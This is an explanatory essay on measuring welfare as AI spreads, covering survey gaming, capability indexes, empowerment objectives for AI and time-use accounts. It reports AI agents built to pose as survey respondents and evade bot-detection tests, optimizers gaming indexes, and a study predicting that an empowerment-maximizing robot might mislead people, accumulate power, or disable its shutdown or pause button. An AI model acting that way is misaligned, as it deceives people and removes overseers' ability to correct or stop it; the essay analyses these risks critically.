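An optimizer could raise the average rating by changing the questionnaire. Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives markedly lower when pollsters had just asked them about politics, so moving the political questions to the end would raise the average. People also tend to give higher ratings to an interviewer than on a form. The OECD lists question placement and mode of interview among the problems its guidelines must address. A fixed questionnaire would prevent most of these tricks, but a ministry could still hold the survey just after a public holiday or a tax rebate.

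Respondents have reasons to misreport their satisfaction once money depends on the result. If a government sends funds to the least satisfied districts, residents gain by understating how satisfied they are. Local officials who are rewarded for improvement gain by coaching residents to overstate it. Some car dealers already do this with customer surveys, telling buyers that anything below full marks counts as a failure. An AI assistant that helped people with official forms could coach millions of them in private.

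The choice of respondents matters as much. Suppose 90 people in 100 rate their lives 8 and the other 10 rate theirs 3, so the average is 7.5. If the survey misses five of those 10 because they are in hospital, in prison or without a fixed address, the average rises to 7.74. It would rise by the same amount if those five people emigrated or died.

Lowering people's expectations is harder to classify. A government, or an AI system that chose what people read, could keep showing them stories about worse times and poorer countries. If people gave their lives higher ratings without feeling any more content, this would be gaming. But some might feel more content, and if welfare is satisfaction with one's life, they would be better off, even if they had also stopped asking for decent housing.

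Mood-altering drugs raise the same difficulty. A pill that cost £500 a year and raised life satisfaction by one point would return £26 of measured benefit for every £1 spent. It could be an excellent treatment for someone with severe depression. But if it were used as a response to mass unemployment, life satisfaction scores would rise while people still had nothing to do. Also asking people whether life feels worthwhile might reveal the difference, unless the pill raised that score too.

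AI companions might affect people more slowly. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment that assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with seeing other people in person and were more likely to return to the chatbot. An optimizer that checked ratings only while people had access to such a system might record that a user was content without detecting what was happening to her friendships.

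### AI systems that answer as people

An optimizer could also answer the survey itself instead of asking people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an AI system built to fill in online questionnaires. It answers as a person with a given age, income, education and home state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It can also imitate human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

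Westwood ran the AI 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When he gave it tasks that are easy for AI and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, it declined 97.7% of the time. Each completed survey cost about five cents to produce, while a typical survey pays respondents $1.50.

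A few such answers can change a close result. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents. Similarly, if 1,500 people report an average life satisfaction of 7.4, adding 100 AI respondents who all answer 9 raises the average to 7.5, which would cost $5 at Westwood's price. If officials believed this increase was real and applied it to 55 million adults, they would record a benefit of £71.5 billion a year.

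Westwood's study won a prize from the journal that published it, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued in *Reply to Westwood* that the study overstated the danger, because passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable identity for months on a platform that tracks accounts and devices. They also complained that Westwood had withheld code. The journal rejected their reply, and two of them have ties to the survey platform Prolific, but their distinction is fair.

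Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how many respondents behave like AI. They looked for tests to tell people from machines and checked them on 211 people watched in person. The best tests examined typing rhythm, set tasks beyond most people's abilities, or hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Among the verified humans, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. On the online platforms, the share ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's share was not significantly different from that of the verified humans.

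Some of those failures may come from people who looked up or pasted their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. This matters less for life satisfaction questions, because people don't need help to choose a number on a scale.

The tests also caught every AI agent designed by experts who didn't know what the tests were. One expert who did know built an agent that evaded every test it tried to. Each survey took the agent 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Zhang and colleagues find that loss reassuring, and it should deter people who fill in surveys for money, but not someone who wants to shift a national statistic, because 100 fake respondents would cost only $623.

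Westwood recommends that survey companies disclose how they verify their members, and that researchers who need reliable data recruit people by postal address or interview them face to face. Identity checks would also help, but they threaten privacy and cannot prove that the person who logged in gave the answers. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests and to try each new one on verified humans.

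National statistical offices can protect a survey from manipulation by outsiders better than commercial panels can, because they can draw a random sample of addresses and send interviewers. These methods give less protection when the government running the survey wants a higher score, unless the statisticians who choose the sample and hold the raw answers are independent of that government.

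## Measure what people are able to do and be

People who have had little for a long time may stop expecting more and rate a bad life highly, even in an honestly run survey. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read, stay healthy or leave a violent husband. This approach doesn't require prices, and it can count people as deprived even if they don't feel deprived.

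### Why goods and contentment are not enough

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagined dividing income between a disabled person and someone who gets twice as much welfare from the same sum. If they share £100 and each person's welfare rises with the square root of income, total welfare is highest when the disabled person gets £20 and the other gets £80. A government that maximized the total would therefore give less to the person with greater needs. Aiming for equal welfare might not help him either, because if he has a cheerful temperament, he may already be as content as everyone else, even though he cannot leave his house. The philosopher John Rawls compared people by their shares of "primary goods", such as income and rights, but an equal share of income includes nothing extra for a wheelchair. Sen concluded that goods matter for what they enable people to do, and that people differ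 in what they can do with the same goods.

What people can do with their income and possessions depends on their surroundings as well as their bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* notes that Sen often cites Adam Smith on how necessities depend on custom. The ancient Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in Smith's Europe a labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Automation could create necessities in the same way. If a landlord starts taking repair requests only through an app, a tenant without a smartphone can no longer get her boiler fixed, even though her income and possessions haven't changed.

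Contentment can also be a poor guide to welfare. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, asked whether we could believe that someone poor, overworked and ill was doing well just because religion, propaganda or custom had taught them to be satisfied. His best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and had not thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme reached them.

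An adaptive preference is a want or standard that has shifted to fit a person's circumstances. Adaptive preferences distort money measures as well as surveys, since a woman who has never imagined learning to read would pay little for lessons. But people do not get used to everything. Life satisfaction surveys detect the harm of unemployment, for example. Sen's argument therefore supports checking people's reports against how they live, but gives little reason to ignore those reports.

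### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. Sen illustrated the difference with two people going hungry, a man who is fasting because he is very religious and a woman who is very poor. Neither is well nourished, but only the man has the capability to be, because he could choose to eat.

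Similarly, suppose one clerk retires early and another loses her job to an AI system, and both receive their old salary. They have the same income and free time, so the Jones and Klenow index would rate them equally. But only the clerk who retired could still be working if she wanted to. A capability measure would record the other clerk's loss of that option, even if she had accepted it.

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether to fix a list of the capabilities that matter. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that Nussbaum's list contains ten "central capabilities" and starts from the bare minimum that human dignity requires. They range from life and bodily health to play and control over one's environment. She wants governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and she does not let a surplus in one make up for a shortfall in another. Sen, in *Human Rights and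 Capabilities*, argues that the choice of capabilities must come from public reasoning. He is willing to name important ones but objects to a final list drawn up by theorists alone.

Nussbaum replies that without a list, the capability approach cannot tell a government what it owes anyone. She also argues that some freedoms, such as a factory owner's freedom to pollute, do not deserve protection. But she treats her list as open to revision, so the two methods differ less in practice than they seem to. If an optimizer is to pursue the result, though, a fixed list leaves out whatever its author overlooked, and an open one gives power to whoever runs the discussion.

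### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. Sen helped to design it, despite his doubts that one crude number could capture so much. It combines health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ 65

education = the average of (expected years of schooling ÷ 18) and (adults' mean years of schooling ÷ 15)

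income = ln(income per person ÷ $100) ÷ ln(750)

A country where life expectancy is 80 years, children can expect 16 years of schooling, adults average 12 years of schooling, and income is $40,000 per person scores 0.923 for health, 0.844 for education and 0.905 for income. Its HDI is 0.890.

The Human Development Index measures life expectancy and schooling without using prices. Its third component, income, stands in for everything else that people can do with money, and it relies on the same price indexes as real GDP. A free AI tutor therefore adds nothing to the income score, although it might eventually raise the education score. The index uses the logarithm of income, so each extra dollar counts for less as a country gets richer, and income above $75,000 per person does not count at all.

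The income score also uses an average. If income per person in the example rose by a third and every dollar went to the owners of capital, the HDI would rise by 0.014. (The UN publishes a separate version that adjusts for inequality.) The government could raise the HDI more, by 0.019, if it kept young people enrolled for two more years, whether or not they learned anything. Expected schooling depends on enrolment, so an optimizer could raise it by signing up every 20-year-old for an online course that an AI system taught and marked.

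### Counting what people lack

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster start from individuals instead of national averages. Their method underlies the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which covers ten things, from nutrition and schooling to electricity and cooking fuel. Analysts set a minimum level and a weight for each. A person is poor if the weighted share of things she lacks reaches a cutoff, which is one third in the global index. Then:

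index = share of people who are poor × average share of things that poor people lack

The index does not depend on prices, so a household with electricity still counts as having it even if automation makes electricity free. The index also falls when a poor person gains something they lacked but remains poor, which a simple count of poor people would miss.

The cutoff makes the index easy to game. Suppose four people out of ten each lack five of ten equally weighted things, and the other six lack nothing. The index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. An optimizer gives each of the four the two cheapest things, perhaps a radio and a better floor. Each of them still lacks three things out of ten, perhaps clean water, enough food and a school. But three out of ten is below the cutoff of one third, so nobody counts as poor and the index falls to 0.

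If lacking even one thing made a person poor, the index would fall only to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, but someone whose only problem was a dirt floor would also count as poor. With the cutoff at one third, an optimizer on a tight budget would neglect the worst off. In a group of ten, giving one thing to a person who lacks four lowers the index by 0.04, while giving one to a person who lacks nine lowers the index by only 0.01.

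### Capability as the basis of economic value

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes redefining economic value so that an AI system's value is the difference it makes to the durable capabilities of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The calculation would account for who gains and for social and ecological limits. It would also cover the organization that uses the system, because the same technology can do good or harm depending on who runs it.

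Ruan gives the example of two firms that use identical AI to halve the work hours needed per unit of output. One dismisses staff quickly and passes the gains mainly to shareholders. The other introduces the system in stages, shares the profits and shortens the working week. The firms would score about equally on productivity statistics, but the second could rank higher under Ruan's theory, even if the transition cost it more.

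The theory sets floors for health, material security, freedom from manipulation, the treatment of minorities and the natural environment. It rules out any intervention that pushes anyone below the basic floors, however large its other benefits. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) formalizes a related idea, a right whose loss no quantity of goods could make up for. On this view, a one-third rise in GDP would not justify leaving displaced clerks destitute.

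Taken literally, such floors would block almost any large reform, since someone nearly always ends up below one, but doing nothing can also leave people below them. Ruan leaves the levels and weights to democratic and professional judgement, so nobody can yet calculate a result or test it. Evaluators would publish a full profile of gains and losses, and add a summary score only for a particular decision. Ruan rejects using that score as a universal reward function, the quantity an AI system learns to maximize.

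### Paternalism and hidden options

An official who calls a contented woman deprived appears to claim to know better than she does how her life is going. Nussbaum answers that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide how to use them. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes her insistence that "the choice is theirs". A woman who is given the chance to learn to read, for example, can turn it down and live as she did before.

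That deals with coercion but not with spending. Reading lessons cost money, and she might have preferred cash or a pilgrimage. Public discussion of the list would give her a say, but she could be outvoted. The capability approach therefore can't avoid overriding some people's priorities, and neither can any government that provides services instead of cash.

Critics also object that nobody can observe a capability. A statistician can see that a man has no car, but not whether he could have had one. For severe deprivation this hardly matters, because very few people choose to drink dirty water or go without medicine for a sick child. For other things, researchers can ask people directly. The European Union's survey of living conditions, for example, asks households without a car whether they cannot afford one or have another reason. Adaptation can affect these answers too, since people may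 say they don't want what they never expected to have.

In a small simulated world, a computer can list everything a person could have done, which no survey can do. AI researchers have used this to give machines the goal of expanding people's options.

### AI systems that try to give people power

Much of this work starts from "empowerment", a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results, so a person who can choose between eight results has 3 bits of empowerment. An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants.

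Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead. For each goal a person might have, their robot estimates the chance that she would achieve it if she tried. Then:

power = log₂(sum over all goals of chance²)

Squaring the chances favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Both have 1 bit of empowerment.

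One test of the idea used a small grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated human and its goal, a green square. The robot had no information about which square was the goal, and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The result shows that helpful behaviour can emerge without a model of what a person wants, but the test covered only a tiny world with one human and no conflict.

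*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from axioms and cites Sen as its inspiration. One axiom departs from Sen by making every goal count equally, whether or not anyone has reason to value it. This makes it unnecessary to list the important capabilities, which Heitzig and Potham consider difficult.

The formula accounts for human error, so the robot will not offer endless choices. If people pick their preferred option from a menu of two about 95% of the time, the menu that scores highest has about 19 options. A person choosing from 19 would get the one she wanted only 53% of the time, but the robot would accept that many mistakes because the formula also rewards variety.

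To share power fairly, the 2025 version gives each person a penalty of 1 divided by the effective number of goals she can achieve, and the robot tries to keep the total penalty low. Heitzig and Potham want this to protect a person's last choice. If two people have two options each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one person's choice raises her penalty to 1, and no gain to the other can compensate. The protection fails with three people, because the total starts at 1.5 and the robot could lower it by leaving one person with no choice and giving the other two more than four options each. Designers can strengthen the aversion to inequality, but making it strong enough to protect one person's last choice against gains to a million others would make the robot ignore almost everyone except the least powerful.

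Their analysis of simple models also predicts some worrying behaviour. The robot might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them to cooperate. It might also gain more power than it gave people. It would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because they would then lose its help permanently. If they relied on it heavily enough, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan for the possibility that it will break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to leave them able to cope without it.

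### Who loses when an assistant helps someone else

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant serving one user affects a bystander it has no instructions to help. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. In each, they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less influence over events than when the assistant acted at random.

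| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: empowerment assistant | Bystander lost influence: goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's path or stopped on the bystander's goal. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user. The percentages count any loss of influence, however small, so they show how often bystanders lost influence but not how much.

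Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to raise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. As with a national index, someone has to choose the weights, in this case how much each person's empowerment counts.

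### An assistant that knows when to stop

Only one of these experiments, a study of programming, had human participants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, reasoned that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the finished program. They trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. To find that point, they used a language model to estimate the probability of each continuation and kept the longest one that stayed above a threshold.

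In simulations with another AI model as the programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with ordinary training on code. Eighteen people then tried both the empowering assistant and a standard one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they preferred the empowering assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, against 6.2%).

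This is encouraging evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but weaker evidence that it makes them more capable. The tasks were all competitive programming problems, and the assistant learned to predict text, not to measure what its users could do. A programmer might enjoy using it and still forget how to write the parts it always filled in.

### Useless options and options on paper

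An optimizer can raise a count of options by adding ones that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways a robot could treat a person who has four possible goals and three moves. The robot could block all four goals but let her flip seven useless switches. At each move she could flip one switch or none, which allows 8³ = 512 sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. It could instead freeze the switches and let her reach any of the goals, which gives 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized empowerment would choose the useless switches.

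They also examine how much an observer could learn from events about which goal a person was pursuing. This measure has a different flaw, which is that it ignores whether the person achieves her goal. With two possible goals, an interface that works 90% of the time scores 0.9 bits. The same interface with its buttons swapped gets the same score, although the person then never gets what she wants.

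Counting achievable goals avoids both mistakes, since a blocked goal adds nothing. But the result depends on which goals count. If each career is one goal, a person who can choose any of four careers has 2 bits of power. If each colour of uniform counts as a goal, a person with only one possible career but a choice of 1,024 colours has 10 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game the measure through its choice of goals. Designers would have to decide which goals matter, the problem Sen and Nussbaum faced with their lists.

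People can also have legal options that they can't use in practice. A government might give everyone the right to appeal against an automated benefits decision, but require a 40-page form and a reply within three days. A poverty index that recorded legal rights would count this as a gain. In principle, Heitzig and Potham's proposed measure would not, because it depends on what people would manage to achieve. But the robot works that out from its own model of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking. If the model predicted that everyone could complete the form in an afternoon, the right of appeal would count almost in full.

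Auditors could test such rights by asking ordinary claimants to use them and recording how many succeed. Counting only the options people already use would be simpler, but the measure would again be one of functionings, and it would miss freedoms that people value but rarely exercise, such as being able to quit a job or leave a marriage.

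## Count how people spend their time

Automation may change every price and wage, but a day will still have 24 hours. *Time Use, Productivity, and Household-centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (Coyle and Nakamura, 2022) describes time as the only resource in truly fixed supply. Even if tuition becomes free, a pupil will still have to give up an afternoon to learn. Time could therefore serve as a unit of value where prices are a poor guide. Economists already use it this way when they express the falling price of light in hours of labour.

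### What an hour online is worth

The economist Gary Becker (1965) gave this idea its theory by treating the cost of time in the same way as the cost of goods. In his model, a household combines time and goods to produce what it wants. For example, it turns food and an hour of cooking into a meal. An hour costs whatever the person could have earned in it. If someone who earns $20 an hour pays $12 for a film and spends three hours on the outing, its full price is $72, and making the ticket free would cut that price by only a sixth.

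Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow used this reasoning to value the internet in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006). Americans spent about 0.2% of their consumer budgets on internet access in 2004, but around 10% of their leisure time online. Higher-paid subscribers, whose time was worth more, spent less of it online. From the size of that difference, Goolsbee and Klenow inferred how strongly people respond to the value of their time, which let them estimate a demand curve without a price. They put the consumer surplus at about 2% of "full income", or several thousand dollars a year per user, about ten times what spending data alone suggested.

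Full income is roughly what a person would earn by working every waking hour, so the estimate shrinks when wages fall. At $30 an hour, 112 waking hours a week come to $3,360, and 2% of that is $67. If automation halves the wage, the same 2% is worth $34, although the internet is as useful as before. People might respond by going online more, but the 2% would have to double to keep the surplus at $67. Someone with no job has no wage to put into the formula. Stating the surplus in time avoids part of the problem, because 2% of 112 hours is 2.2 hours at either wage.

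### Accounts built on household time

Coyle and Nakamura want statistical offices to publish experimental accounts of how households divide their time between paid work, unpaid work at home and leisure, and how people feel during each. Digital technology keeps moving tasks between firms and households, and GDP covers only the firms' side. Suppose a bank replaces its phone clerks with an automated menu, and a call that took the customer five minutes now takes 15. The bank's productivity rises, but the customer loses ten minutes that no national account records. Coyle and Nakamura mention the term "time tax" for such transfers. Online banking, by contrast, has saved many people the time they spent queuing at the branch.

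A time account would also have to distinguish services that should be fast from those that should be slow. An audit that takes a day instead of a week is an improvement if the quality is the same. But in intensive-care nursing or childcare, more time with each person may be what makes the service good. A rule that always counts fewer hours per unit of output as higher productivity would therefore mismeasure nursing and childcare.

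To get a total in money, statisticians have to put a price on unpaid hours. Britain's Office for National Statistics uses what the person could have earned, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses what a household worker would charge. An hour of cooking by a surgeon might be worth $150 by the British method and $15 by the American one. The true value may lie outside that range, because how much people value an hour off also depends on how much they like their work. A worker who earns $20 an hour but would take $5 less if the job weren't unpleasant values an extra hour off at $15. If he enjoys the job, he values the hour off at more than $20. Coyle and Nakamura suggest asking people how much pay they would want for an extra hour at a "neutral" job, one that is neither stressful nor fun.

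Researchers could also ask how much time, instead of money, people would spend to obtain something. Coyle and Nakamura think this would be fairer, since rich and poor people have the same number of hours in a day. But people differ greatly in how much of that time is free. A retired man might queue for two hours to see a doctor, while a mother with two jobs could spare only ten minutes, however ill she was. Measuring value in time would therefore give more weight to people with more free time, much as measuring it in money gives more weight to the rich.

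### What the diaries record

All these proposals depend on time-use surveys. In the American one, an interviewer telephones a randomly chosen person aged 15 or over and goes through the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., asking what they did, for how long, where and with whom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) covers about 6,100 people interviewed in 2025. People spent an average of 9.8 hours a day on sleep and personal care, 5.2 hours on leisure and sports, 3.3 hours on work and 2 hours on household activities, counting workers and non-workers and all seven days of the week. Women spent 2.4 hours on household activities and men 1.6.

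Americans socialized for an average of 35 minutes a day in 2025, down from 41 in 2015, and the share who did any socializing on a given day fell from 38% to 30%. Average time spent on games and leisure computer use, including social media, rose from 25 minutes a day to 37. Americans still watched television for an average of 2.6 hours a day.

The survey records only a person's main activity, with an exception for childcare. Someone who checks her phone throughout dinner is recorded only as eating dinner. Coyle and Nakamura stress this overlap because people use phones in the background or to fill time they would otherwise spend waiting. They argue that statisticians need more detailed and regular data on it. In *Tracking time in a digital world*, Sullivan, Gershuny and Lamote de Grignon Perez discuss online diaries as a way to collect such data in Britain, and note that official reviews there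 have called for more attention to time use.

### The U-index

A diary of activities does not show whether people enjoyed them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and three co-authors developed the day reconstruction method to measure that too. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as a commute or a lunch, and describe what they were doing and who was with them. Then they rate how strongly they felt each of several emotions during each episode, from 0 (not at all) to 6. Reconstructing the day in detail helps them remember how a particular lunch felt instead of how they think lunches usually feel.

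How much people say they enjoy an activity can depend heavily on whether they rate it in general or rate a specific episode of it. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *National Time Accounting*, compared two groups of women in Texas. Childcare ranked second out of 13 activities for enjoyment among those who rated activities in general, but ninth among those who rated episodes from the day before.

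To summarize the ratings, they proposed the U-index (U for "unpleasant"), the share of waking time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if its strongest feeling was negative. Someone who rates a meeting 4 for stress and 3 for happiness had an unpleasant meeting, and so did someone who uses only the bottom of the scale and rates it 2 for stress and 1 for happiness. The index is therefore much less affected than life satisfaction by differences in how people use a scale. The economist William Nordhaus objected that feelings have no common zero or unit. *Rejoinder* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) replies that the index only requires each person to know which feeling was stronger at the time.

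In 2006 they collected these ratings by telephone from 3,982 Americans, asking each about three randomly chosen moments of the day. The overall U-index was 18.6%.

| Activity | Time spent in an unpleasant state | Average happiness (0–6) | Average stress (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports and exercise | 7.4% | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Eating and drinking | 9.7% | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Socializing | 13.5% | 4.7 | 1.2 |
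| Childcare | 15.6% | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Watching television | 18.1% | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Housework | 24.0% | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Paid work | 26.9% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Education | 32.3% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Caring for adults | 33.8% | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Memory seems accurate enough for averages like these. When 168 workers reported their feelings both on a handheld computer during the day and by telephone a day later, activities ranked similarly under both methods (a correlation of 0.83). For individual moments that both methods covered, the correlation was only 0.54.

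The U-index can reverse a comparison based on life satisfaction. In surveys of women in Columbus, Ohio, and Rennes, France, 26% of the Americans and 13% of the French said they were very satisfied with their lives. But the Americans spent 18.8% of their time in an unpleasant state, and the French 16.0%. Just over a third of that gap came from how the two groups divided their day, since the French spent less of it working and more of it eating. The rest came from how they felt while doing the same things.

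Krueger and colleagues also applied the 2006 ratings to diaries going back to 1965. By this measure, the U-index for Americans fell only from 20.1% to 19.6% in 40 years, while real GDP per person more than doubled. Men's U-index fell by about one percentage point, a third of the difference between a weekday and a weekend, and women's did not fall. People did fewer chores, but they spent less time on the most engaging kinds of leisure and more watching television.

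This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it looks, because the calculation assumes that an hour of housework felt the same in 1965 as in 2006. A better washing machine could therefore lower the index only by reducing the time spent washing. Differences between activities also accounted for only 6% of the variation in happiness across episodes. The index would barely change with the recent move from friends to screens, since socializing scored 13.5% in 2006 and relaxing and leisure, the group closest to games and computer use, scored 13.4%. Only new ratings of feelings could show whether people now enjoy their evenings less.

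### The hours that AI saves

If AI does part of a person's work, time accounts should show how the person spends the hours saved. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers in November 2024 how much time generative AI had saved them in the previous week. Users reported saving 5.4% of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers, including those who did not use it, was 1.4%.

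People who save time at work do not necessarily go home earlier. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to administrative records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but their recorded hours and pay had not changed noticeably. Employers and workers seem to have used the time for more work. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do far more of a job unaided, so AI could probably save more hours now.

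Official time-use diaries show even less about time saved at home, because they record that someone planned a holiday or filled in a tax form but not whether a chatbot helped. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025) put American leisure at 5.07 hours a day. The figure for 2025 was 5.16 hours, but nothing connects the increase of about five minutes to AI. The 2025 survey also lacks diaries for six weeks of the autumn because of the government shutdown.

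### Chosen and unchosen hours

A clerk who loses her job to an AI system gains about eight free hours every working day. An account that counted leisure as a benefit would show her life improving, as the Jones and Klenow index can. Coyle and Nakamura recognize the problem and describe unemployment as forced "leisure". Without her salary, the clerk can't buy much of what makes free time enjoyable, and she may have to spend more of it on chores she used to pay others to do.

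Evidence on how unemployed people feel during the day is mixed. Krueger and colleagues found that unemployed Americans spent more time in an unpleasant state than people with jobs, and were especially sad while looking for work or watching television. Their mood improved at weekends, perhaps because other people were off work too. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), a German study by Andreas Knabe and colleagues, found that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than employed people during similar activities. But they spent the hours when others were at work on more pleasant activities, and felt about as good over the whole day. A government that measured only daily feelings might conclude from the German study that mass unemployment does little harm.

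More free time does not always go with higher wellbeing, even among people who have jobs. Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield analysed American surveys in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (2021) and found that wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day, levelled off, and declined beyond about five. They also ran experiments that asked people to imagine having a lot of free time, and the decline was weaker when participants imagined spending it with others or on something productive. The surveys show only a correlation. Depression, for example, could both lower wellbeing and leave someone with empty days. But the surveys give little support to the idea that a machine that frees ten hours a day does five times as much good as one that frees two.

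Defenders of time accounts can reply that diaries can record more than hours and moods. The economist George Loewenstein questioned how far the U-index captures what makes life worthwhile. Krueger and colleagues conceded that it leaves out meaning and fulfilment, and suggested also asking people whether each use of their time was meaningful or a waste. An interviewer could ask the clerk whether she would rather have been at work, which would distinguish her from someone who had retired early.

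In *Discretionary Time* (2008), Robert Goodin and colleagues proposed measuring control over time directly. They estimate how many hours a person must spend earning enough to stay out of poverty, keeping a home going and looking after their body. The remaining hours are discretionary, however the person uses them. Suppose it takes $400 a week to stay out of poverty. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour needs four hours of paid work, and a cleaner who earns $12.50 needs 32. If both work 40 hours, the lawyer has 28 more discretionary hours, other things being equal, because she could cut her hours much further without falling into poverty. For a clerk whom nobody will hire, no number of hours would be enough. This measure fits the complaint about unemployment much better than a count of leisure does, but it depends on wages and prices, which it was supposed to do without.

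### Gaming the hours

Steering people away from difficult activities would easily lower the U-index. Suppose someone is awake for 16 hours, and 3.2 of them are unpleasant, so her U-index is 20%. Two of the unpleasant hours are hard but useful effort, such as studying for an exam or looking after her father. If an AI system persuades her to spend those two hours on mildly pleasant scrolling, her U-index falls to 7.5% (1.2 ÷ 16). A ministry could do something similar nationally. Based on the 2006 ratings, moving one hour a day from caring for adults to watching television would lower the index by about one percentage point, as much as it fell for American men over 40 years.

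A sedative would also lower her U-index, because the index covers only waking hours. If she slept through the same two hours, it would be 1.2 ÷ 14, or 8.6%. An optimizer would have no reason to help the people who suffer most first. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their index leaves out the intensity of feelings, just as a poverty rate leaves out how poor people are. Relieving an hour in which an office worker's stress slightly exceeds his happiness counts for as much as ending an hour of agony, and is much easier. Asking people whether their time was meaningful would expose some of these tricks, unless the same AI system also influenced the answers.

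Accounts of household time can also mislead. A company could claim that its AI system saved time by counting the minutes its staff no longer spent on calls and leaving out the minutes its customers spent arguing with a chatbot. A government could classify gardening, cooking or time with children as leisure and report that unpaid work had fallen. Goolsbee and Klenow's method has a different weakness, because it treats more time on a service as a sign of more value. If a travel app took 20 minutes to find a train instead of two, each search would look ten times as valuable. Their inference is sound only if people freely choose how long to use a service and nobody designs it to keep them there.

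### When platforms made time the target

Online platforms have already tried using time spent as a measure of value. YouTube used to favour videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 it began to favour videos that people kept watching. It also set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in 2016. Watch time was a better proxy for value than clicks, since people tend to close a video that has tricked them. But people can also keep watching a video they later wish they had turned off.

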